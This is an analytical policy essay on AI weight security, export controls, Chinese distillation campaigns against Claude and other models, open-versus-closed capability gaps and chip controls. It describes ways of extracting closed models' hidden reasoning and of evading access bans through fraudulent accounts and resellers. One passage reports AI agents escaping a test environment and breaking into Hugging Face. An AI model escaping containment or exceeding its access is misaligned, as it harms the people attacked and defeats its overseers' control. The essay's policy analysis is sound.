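The standard account of weight security is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote in 2024 for the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 ways to attack weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The methods range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and tampering with hardware before delivery. The report sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last.

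| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
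| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Much of the advice for the lower levels is ordinary good practice, such as keeping few copies of the weights, letting few people near them, watching for insider threats and paying outside experts to attempt a break-in. SL5 requires much more, including networks with no outside connections and hardware that protects the weights even while the model is running. Nevo and colleagues expected SL5 to take years to reach and to require help from government security agencies.

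One of their proposals is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, since a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. The 24 chips that can run Kimi K3 produce about 11,500 tokens a second, or roughly 46 kilobytes of text. If the outgoing connection were limited to that rate, a thief using all of it would need about 13 months to copy the 1.56-terabyte file. The protection weakens as the service grows. A data centre with 24,000 chips behind one shared connection needs a thousand times the capacity, which would let a thief copy the file in under ten hours. To keep the protection, the developer would have to limit each small group of machines separately.

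Developers don't publicly state their security level, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, so outside estimates are largely guesswork. Anthropic is a partial exception. In May 2025 it adopted limits on outgoing data and other measures aimed mainly at attackers other than states, which corresponds roughly to SL3. Work on SL5, the highest level, is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is only the first version of the detailed requirements.

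### What a legal control adds to security

Export controls on weights would do little directly to stop theft by spy agencies, which don't apply for licences. Hacking and stealing trade secrets are already crimes, so a control would give prosecutors one more charge against people who mostly live beyond their reach. It could help indirectly by requiring developers to meet a security level, but a government can require this without export law. If the best-protected developers are near SL3, a determined state can probably steal their weights regardless of export rules.

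A legal control does more about transfers like Mistral's, where a developer willingly gives a customer the file. Suppose a developer installs a closed model with ten foreign customers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 per cent

With two customers, the overall risk would be about 10 per cent. It would be about the same with ten customers if better security cut each one's risk to 1 per cent. A licensing rule can reduce both the number of customers and the risk at each one, by limiting who receives the weights and setting conditions for storing them. The January 2025 rule did this through its security standards for recipients. The benefit is small as long as developers rarely hand over their best weights.

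### How distillation works

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights, by distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the original method in 2015 for models that recognise images and speech. It trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible label. The equivalent for a language model is the probability of every possible next token, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't reveal all those probabilities. Distillers now mostly use the teacher's written answers. For that reason, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, prefers to call the practice training on synthetic data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

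Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software. It collects 100,000 faulty programs, each with a test that shows whether a repair works. It then opens accounts with the teacher's developer, sends in the programs and saves the answers. After discarding the repairs that fail their tests, it trains its own model on the rest. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the training program tries to reduce

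loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 1 per cent, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. At 50 per cent it adds only 0.7. Training therefore makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote, and with enough varied examples it learns to repair programs that were not in the set.

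The answers are more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that many US developers therefore hide their models' reasoning, but that carefully written prompts can still reveal it. The paper adds that a teacher can also clean a student's training data by picking out errors and duplicates, and grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for work that a simple test can't check, such as translating a large program into another language without breaking it.

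At every step, the distiller uses the teacher model through the same interface as an ordinary customer. Better security for the weights file doesn't prevent this, because the distiller never accesses the file.

Distillation can also be cheap. In March 2023 Stanford researchers bought 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to fine-tune the smallest Llama, all for less than 600 dollars. In a small comparison, the result followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model. Two months later, Berkeley researchers found that such imitations copied ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge, and closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the examples didn't cover. A company that wants to copy a model's broad abilities therefore needs far more examples, and has to choose them carefully.

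### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It reported that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to CNAS, Lambert estimates that these exchanges totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table divides his estimate among the three companies by their number of exchanges, assuming that all exchanges were equally long.

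| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1–4 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 30–80 billion | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 120–310 billion | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also asked for harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid subjects that China censors. When Anthropic released a new model during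 MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It published these conclusions but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify them. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and campaigns for chip controls. But OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes OpenAI's memo to a House committee, in which the company alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and hidden their traffic behind third-party services. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, without naming a company.

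In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, telling Congress that Alibaba employees had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain 28.8 million outputs between 22 April and 5 June, according to Hindustan Times' *How China is threatening US national security through AI theft*. That averages about 26 outputs per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might request, so a provider could hardly spot such a campaign by looking at one account at a time. Alibaba reportedly responded by banning its own staff from using Claude.

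*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published in September 2026 by the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and state that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

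The dates give reason for caution about some of the details. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek first released R1 in January of that year. The list may include models used to train later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the agencies don't explain the discrepancy. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Fable's answers can hardly have affected more than the last weeks of Kimi K3's training.

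The Chinese embassy in Washington called the US government's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* reports that by September the Chinese government was threatening countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese developers. American companies also train on rivals' outputs. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

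### How much the distillers gained

These campaigns almost certainly took place, given that three competing developers and the US government describe much the same methods. Their effect on Chinese models is far less certain. According to CNAS, measuring it directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody outside the Chinese companies has the data or the starting model.

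CNAS nevertheless believes that the gains are large. It argues that companies in such a competitive market would not spend so much effort on something that wasn't worthwhile, and cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese developers to stop relying on shortcuts. It also compares the tokens taken from Claude with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning of R1. MiniMax took perhaps 20 to 50 times that amount. But DeepSeek's detected use of Claude comes to less than R1's fine-tuning set, so most of that data must have come from somewhere else, possibly from OpenAI's models or DeepSeek's own.

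The best-known estimate of distillation's overall effect comes from an unnamed source close to Anthropic, reported by Hindustan Times, which cites the New York Post. The source said China was six to nine months behind the United States and would be more than 18 months behind without distillation. This is weak evidence because it is a guess from an anonymous source with an interest in the matter.

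Several independent writers think distillation has a smaller effect. According to *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a technical blog post, a frontier model's answers give a student model a very good start in reasoning but are far from the main source of Chinese progress, which would not slow much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing those answers would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers such as Moonshot. Large companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data, and China could build an industry to supply the rest. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

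The doubters are more convincing about the long run than about any one model. A few months' head start matters a great deal to a company about to release a product, and it could renew that head start by distilling each new American model. But a company that mostly copies another's models has trouble overtaking it. Companies that release models close to the frontier must also be good at the parts of training that distillation doesn't supply.

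#### Whether chip controls limit distillation

Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale takes advanced chips, and that chip controls therefore limit it too. Whether this is true depends on the method. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token. Training a model like it on all 400 billion tokens in Lambert's upper estimate would take about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, which a thousand H100s could do in a week. Chip controls are unlikely to prevent a training run of that size.

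The developer's own chips matter more when the teacher model only grades the student model's work. The student then has to generate huge numbers of attempts on its developer's chips, and only the grading runs on American ones. The developer also needs chips for the original training run that produces a student capable enough to improve. Distillation therefore reduces the need for chips, but a company that has very few can't use it to reach the frontier.

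### The US government's response

In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, Kratsios promised that the government would share intelligence with American developers and look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that President Trump was about to visit Beijing to seek economic concessions. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported that the State Department also sent a cable, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, telling its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

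In the September advisory, the agencies told developers to check customers' identities and to look for accounts that run around the clock or reach their usage limit as soon as they open. They also suggested quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers or switching them to a weaker model, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports. This makes the stolen data less valuable without warning the distiller, but a customer whom the developer wrongly suspects could also get poor answers without knowing why.

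A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract abilities from American models, and consider sanctions against them (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it.

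BIS can act without a new law by putting a company on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods and technology under the EAR. Just Security recommends listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then imposing financial sanctions if they continue. It considers criminal charges less promising, because courts might not treat a model's answers as trade secrets and could rarely get hold of defendants in China. It also concedes that listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and that a listing alone did not stop them from renting chips abroad. The November 2026 remote-access rule was meant to close the rental gap.

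An Entity List designation would mainly make it harder for a Chinese AI developer to get American chips. It would not block the developer's requests to Claude. The government would therefore be using a chip control to punish distillation, and the United States would lose that punishment if it gave up all controls on chips.

### Why a weight control also needs an access control

The January 2025 rule did not restrict online access to models, so a Chinese developer could have kept collecting Claude's answers under the rule, and only Anthropic's terms of service would have prohibited it. Controls on weights become less effective as rivals can gain more from a model's answers alone. To prevent this kind of imitation, a government also has to control access, as the US government did for two models in June 2026.

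Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers was a private access control, and the distillers got past it. CNAS points out that cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to several developers' models and promise customers not to show their requests to those developers. If a distiller reaches Claude through Amazon, Anthropic may see little or none of the campaign. A distiller can also divide its requests between several providers, so that each sees only a fragment. A law could require every provider and reseller, including those with less reason than Anthropic to stop distillation, to verify customers and share warning signs, though this would somewhat reduce customers' privacy. American law would have much less effect on resellers inside China.

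Strict identity checks would not stop customers from passing on the model's outputs. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying conversation records from legitimate account holders. A government could ban these sales, but a saved conversation is text, which is even easier to copy than a weights file.

A developer can prevent nearly all of this by offering a model only to a few organisations it knows well, as Anthropic has done with Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. That also keeps the model from most of the people who would pay for it, in allied countries as well as in China. Such a restriction may make sense for one unusually dangerous ability, but applying it to frontier models in general would take away much of the income that pays for developing them.

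Access controls also can't stop developers from distilling models whose weights are already public. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, expects developers to keep using strong open-weight models as teachers, which removes the need to query Claude or GPT. Once one Chinese company has distilled an American model and published the new model's weights, every other developer can run that model on its own chips and train on its outputs, without an account with the American company.

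## Measurements of the gap between open and closed models

A weight control achieves little once an equally capable model is free to download, so its value depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up. If an open model matches a closed one after g months, and the closed weights would leak after L months, the control denies outsiders the closed model's abilities for at most

min(g, L) months.

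Better security raises L. But g depends on what other developers, many of them Chinese, decide to publish.

### General ability

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the best closed model was no better than today's best open one. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate, covering the period since January 2023, was three months.

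Epoch made the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May and averaged the results. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results at random and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. An open model that is probably still worse can pass this test. When Epoch instead required the open model to score higher, the estimated gap grew to six months.

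Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, had scored 153.5. The open model's score was still lower, but the margins of error overlap, so the two might count as equal under the lenient test.

The average gap in ability was 8 ECI points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so "four months" understates the gap.

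The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, measured a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Its method comes from exam statistics and treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

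p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fits θ and δ to the results, then converts each model's ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

In DeepSeek's own tests, its model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI reproduced one of those results, so its disagreement with DeepSeek is probably due more to the choice of tests than to a faulty set-up.

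| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language, private) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles, public) | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% |

Developers can tune their models to public tests, which may explain some of this pattern. But the hacking puzzles are also public, and they show the widest gap in the table. The mathematics and science tests are also too easy to separate strong models, since both models score at least 90 per cent on them.

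Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open model at that time and rates its overall ability close to GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so the lag is about six months. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, although Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

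### Why the estimates differ

Private tests generally show a wider gap than public benchmarks do. Epoch acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder on public benchmark scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers.

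Interconnects, the newsletter that Nathan Lambert writes for, objects that CAISI's overall scores depend heavily on its choice of benchmarks. It puts the ECI gap at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1, and criticises both organisations for testing models with very simple software. Programmers use models through tools such as Claude Code, which let the models do more, and developers train their models to work with them. Better tools might narrow or widen the gap, depending on which models gain more from them.

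The date of the comparison also affects the measured lag. CAISI compared each open model with older closed ones at about the time of the open model's release, when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Epoch's average includes those waiting periods, which should make its figure longer than CAISI's. Epoch's figure is shorter, so other differences must explain it, most likely the lenient test for catching up and the choice of benchmarks.

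None of these methods directly measures how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. They measure how long open models took to match earlier ones, and the best closed models sometimes improve suddenly. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Epoch also leaves out models without enough public test results, so it misses some of the strongest models that companies keep to themselves, which a weight control would be meant to protect.

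### Hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures the gap in cyber abilities alone. It puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It adds that a model with the hacking skills may still get stuck because it can't sustain a long plan.

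Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will repeat those jumps.

#### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model immediately beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by Arena, a company that ranks models by users' preferences. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much weaker results on hacking.

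The first test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

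| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The 76.2 per cent figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The other figures come from the institutes themselves.

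The institutes call these results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

An attacker who holds the weights can also keep trying. If Kimi K3 succeeds in one attempt out of ten, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best closed models. The institutes capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, so ten attempts use at most a billion tokens, which the 24 H100s that can run the model could process in about a day. On a real network, though, the first failures might alert the defenders. More attempts also help little with a task the model can't do at all, which may be true of code execution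 in Chrome.

The closed models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so the figures measure their full ability, not what an ordinary customer could get. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For a criminal choosing between a filtered American service and an unfiltered open model, the practical gap is smaller than the gap in the table.

Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found a much smaller difference, but it compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability.

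#### GLM-5.3 and later tests

A separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes Kimi K3 as substantially more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's harder test set, the model made progress but had no verified successes.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find and exploit security flaws. It judged the model so good at this that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the alarm might be greater than the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to execute code on any ExploitBench task.

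Results from October make that comparison less reassuring. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked six releases of the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers had published security fixes in its source code but had not yet delivered them to users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks that needed only one click by the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. As in ExploitBench, the model started from a known fix, but the browser and probably the budget were different, so the results don't show how much GLM-5.3 improved on Kimi K3.

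Epoch also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on a cyber version of its index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The main estimates follow.

| Source and date | Open models tested | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best at each date since 2023 | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best at each date in 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
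| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The lags for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's rows are based on the release dates of the closed models that CAISI judged similar to it. The table doesn't show a clear trend because the rows differ in method as well as date. AISI's comparison with its own earlier tests is better evidence that the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Distillation of American models may be part of the reason.

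### How widely people use open models

Adoption of Chinese open models affects how much an export control on weights hurts American developers more than it affects how well the control works. If foreign companies already build on Chinese open models, an American developer that can't send its weights abroad loses customers to those models.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites the most quoted figure, an estimate by the venture capital firm a16z that about 80 per cent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The estimate excludes startups that use only closed models. If a quarter of all startups used open models, 20 per cent of the total would depend on Chinese ones. The estimate also excludes the banks, governments and manufacturers that might want an American model on their own servers.

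Other common measures have different limitations. Download counts include automated downloads and people who try a model once, while a hosting company can serve a million users from a single download. Counts of derived models include thousands of published experiments that nobody uses, but miss companies' private versions. Services that route requests to many models can report each model's share of their traffic, but that traffic excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run open models themselves. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 allows companies to run the model themselves, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

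None of these measures shows whether the work is valuable. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in January 2025. But they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. If they are right, old download figures understate the competition that a control on American weights would now face.

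### What a lag of a few months is worth

On one reading, these measurements imply that a unilateral control on weights is nearly worthless. The January 2025 rule gave companies a year to meet its security standards for storing weights. With a lag of four to eight months, anyone could have downloaded an open model as capable as one from January 2025 well before that deadline. Models behind the frontier can also be useful. Chatham House argues that British startups need cheap open models to compete, even though better closed ones exist.

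A control would apply to each new model, so it could keep users of open models some months behind permanently. That lag would matter in a close military or commercial race. But China's developers would be about that far behind even without the control, because American companies already keep their best weights secret.

On the other reading, the gap is what AISI calls "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Six months is enough to repair a great deal of software, but defenders also have to deliver the repairs in that time. The gap is less useful to organisations that install updates slowly, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show that publishing a fix can itself give attackers what they need.

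Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos has the stronger argument for organisations with few technical staff, which are very different from an AI company like Hugging Face.

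The claim that the gap is widest in the most dangerous abilities is only partly true. Kimi K3's results support it, since the model got top marks for front-end coding but did not achieve code execution in Chrome. However, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and only four months behind on cyber. Open models seem to be furthest behind on the hardest hacking tasks, where closed models have recently jumped ahead, rather than on hacking in general. Z.ai's decision to train GLM-5.3 for this work suggests a developer can also close such a gap on purpose.

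The defensive argument is therefore strongest for a few new models with unusual cyber ability, and for a limited time. It justifies keeping their weights secret and restricting who can use them while defenders catch up. It is a much weaker reason to license the export of every large closed model, since most will soon have a free equivalent. How soon depends largely on Chinese developers, some of whom have withheld weights since October.

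## What the chip controls have achieved

Like weights, restricted chips reach people who aren't supposed to have them. Smugglers may have supplied a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies rented additional computing power abroad. Even so, China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, and its developers say the shortage holds them back.

### How the limits have moved

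The October 2022 controls covered advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and some of the machinery for making chips, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The original limit depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which was as fast as an H100 at arithmetic but had slower links. A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), and Nvidia designed the much slower H20 to comply. Since April 2025 the H20 has needed a licence too.

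In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls. It now decides case by case whether to license exports of chips like the H200 to China, instead of presuming it will refuse. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its remote users. Total sales of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half its sales in the United States.

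| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | Presumption of denial from 2022; case by case since January 2026 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 80 GB | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | Case by case since January 2026 |
| B300 | About 54,000 | 288 GB | Presumption of denial |

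The change is a large concession because the H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20. The sales cap also seems to be calculated using past American sales, so a well-established chip would start with a generous allowance.

The policy treats a Chinese company differently depending on where it puts the chips. BIS decides case by case whether to license shipments of H200s from the United States to the company's data centre in Shanghai, but its default is still to refuse a licence for shipments to the same company's data centre in Kuala Lumpur.

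### Evidence of a shortage

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. A month later Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could put huge amounts of compute into research, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers.

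These statements are more believable because they embarrass a government that wants its companies to rely on Chinese chips, though a shortage is also a convenient excuse for a developer that is behind.

Service interruptions are weaker evidence of the controls' effect, because American developers also limit usage when demand exceeds their chip capacity. DeepSeek stopped selling API credit for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it lacked server capacity, and Z.ai rationed new subscriptions to its coding service in January 2026. The Financial Times reported stronger evidence in August 2025. DeepSeek had delayed a new model after repeated technical failures in training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training.

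National totals also show a large American lead. Gomes cites 2025 data from Epoch AI that give the United States about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Epoch AI's estimates imply that by the end of 2025 China had acquired computing power equal to roughly 1.9 million H100s, including smuggled chips. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the chips it makes for Google, according to Epoch AI.

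Before the controls took full effect, Nvidia made 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue in China and a few other restricted countries. If China would otherwise have kept a similar share of the world's AI chips, the controls have cut its share by roughly a third. This comparison is crude because one company's revenue differs from a country's stock of chips, and it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

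#### Chips made in China

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly aimed for 400,000, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch judged even 400,000 too few for frontier training, because many developers shared the supply and the chips often had defects.

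Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each is roughly 80 per cent as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about 480,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped that much computing power about every three weeks in the third quarter.

Controls on chipmaking machinery and high-bandwidth memory help keep Chinese output low, but they also have gaps. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) said advanced Chinese chip factories could still get essential tools, parts and servicing from US allies. He wanted restrictions to cover all of China, because a list of named companies could not keep up with the country's chip industry.

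#### Better models despite fewer chips

Despite the shortage, Chinese developers' best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. The chip controls have failed if their purpose was to stop China from building advanced models. They may have slowed China down, but nobody can observe how large the gap would be without them. Distillation may also have hidden some of the effect of having fewer chips.

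The evidence is stronger that the controls limit how much AI Chinese companies can run. Lin complained about this limit, because a company that needs its chips to serve customers has fewer left for experiments.

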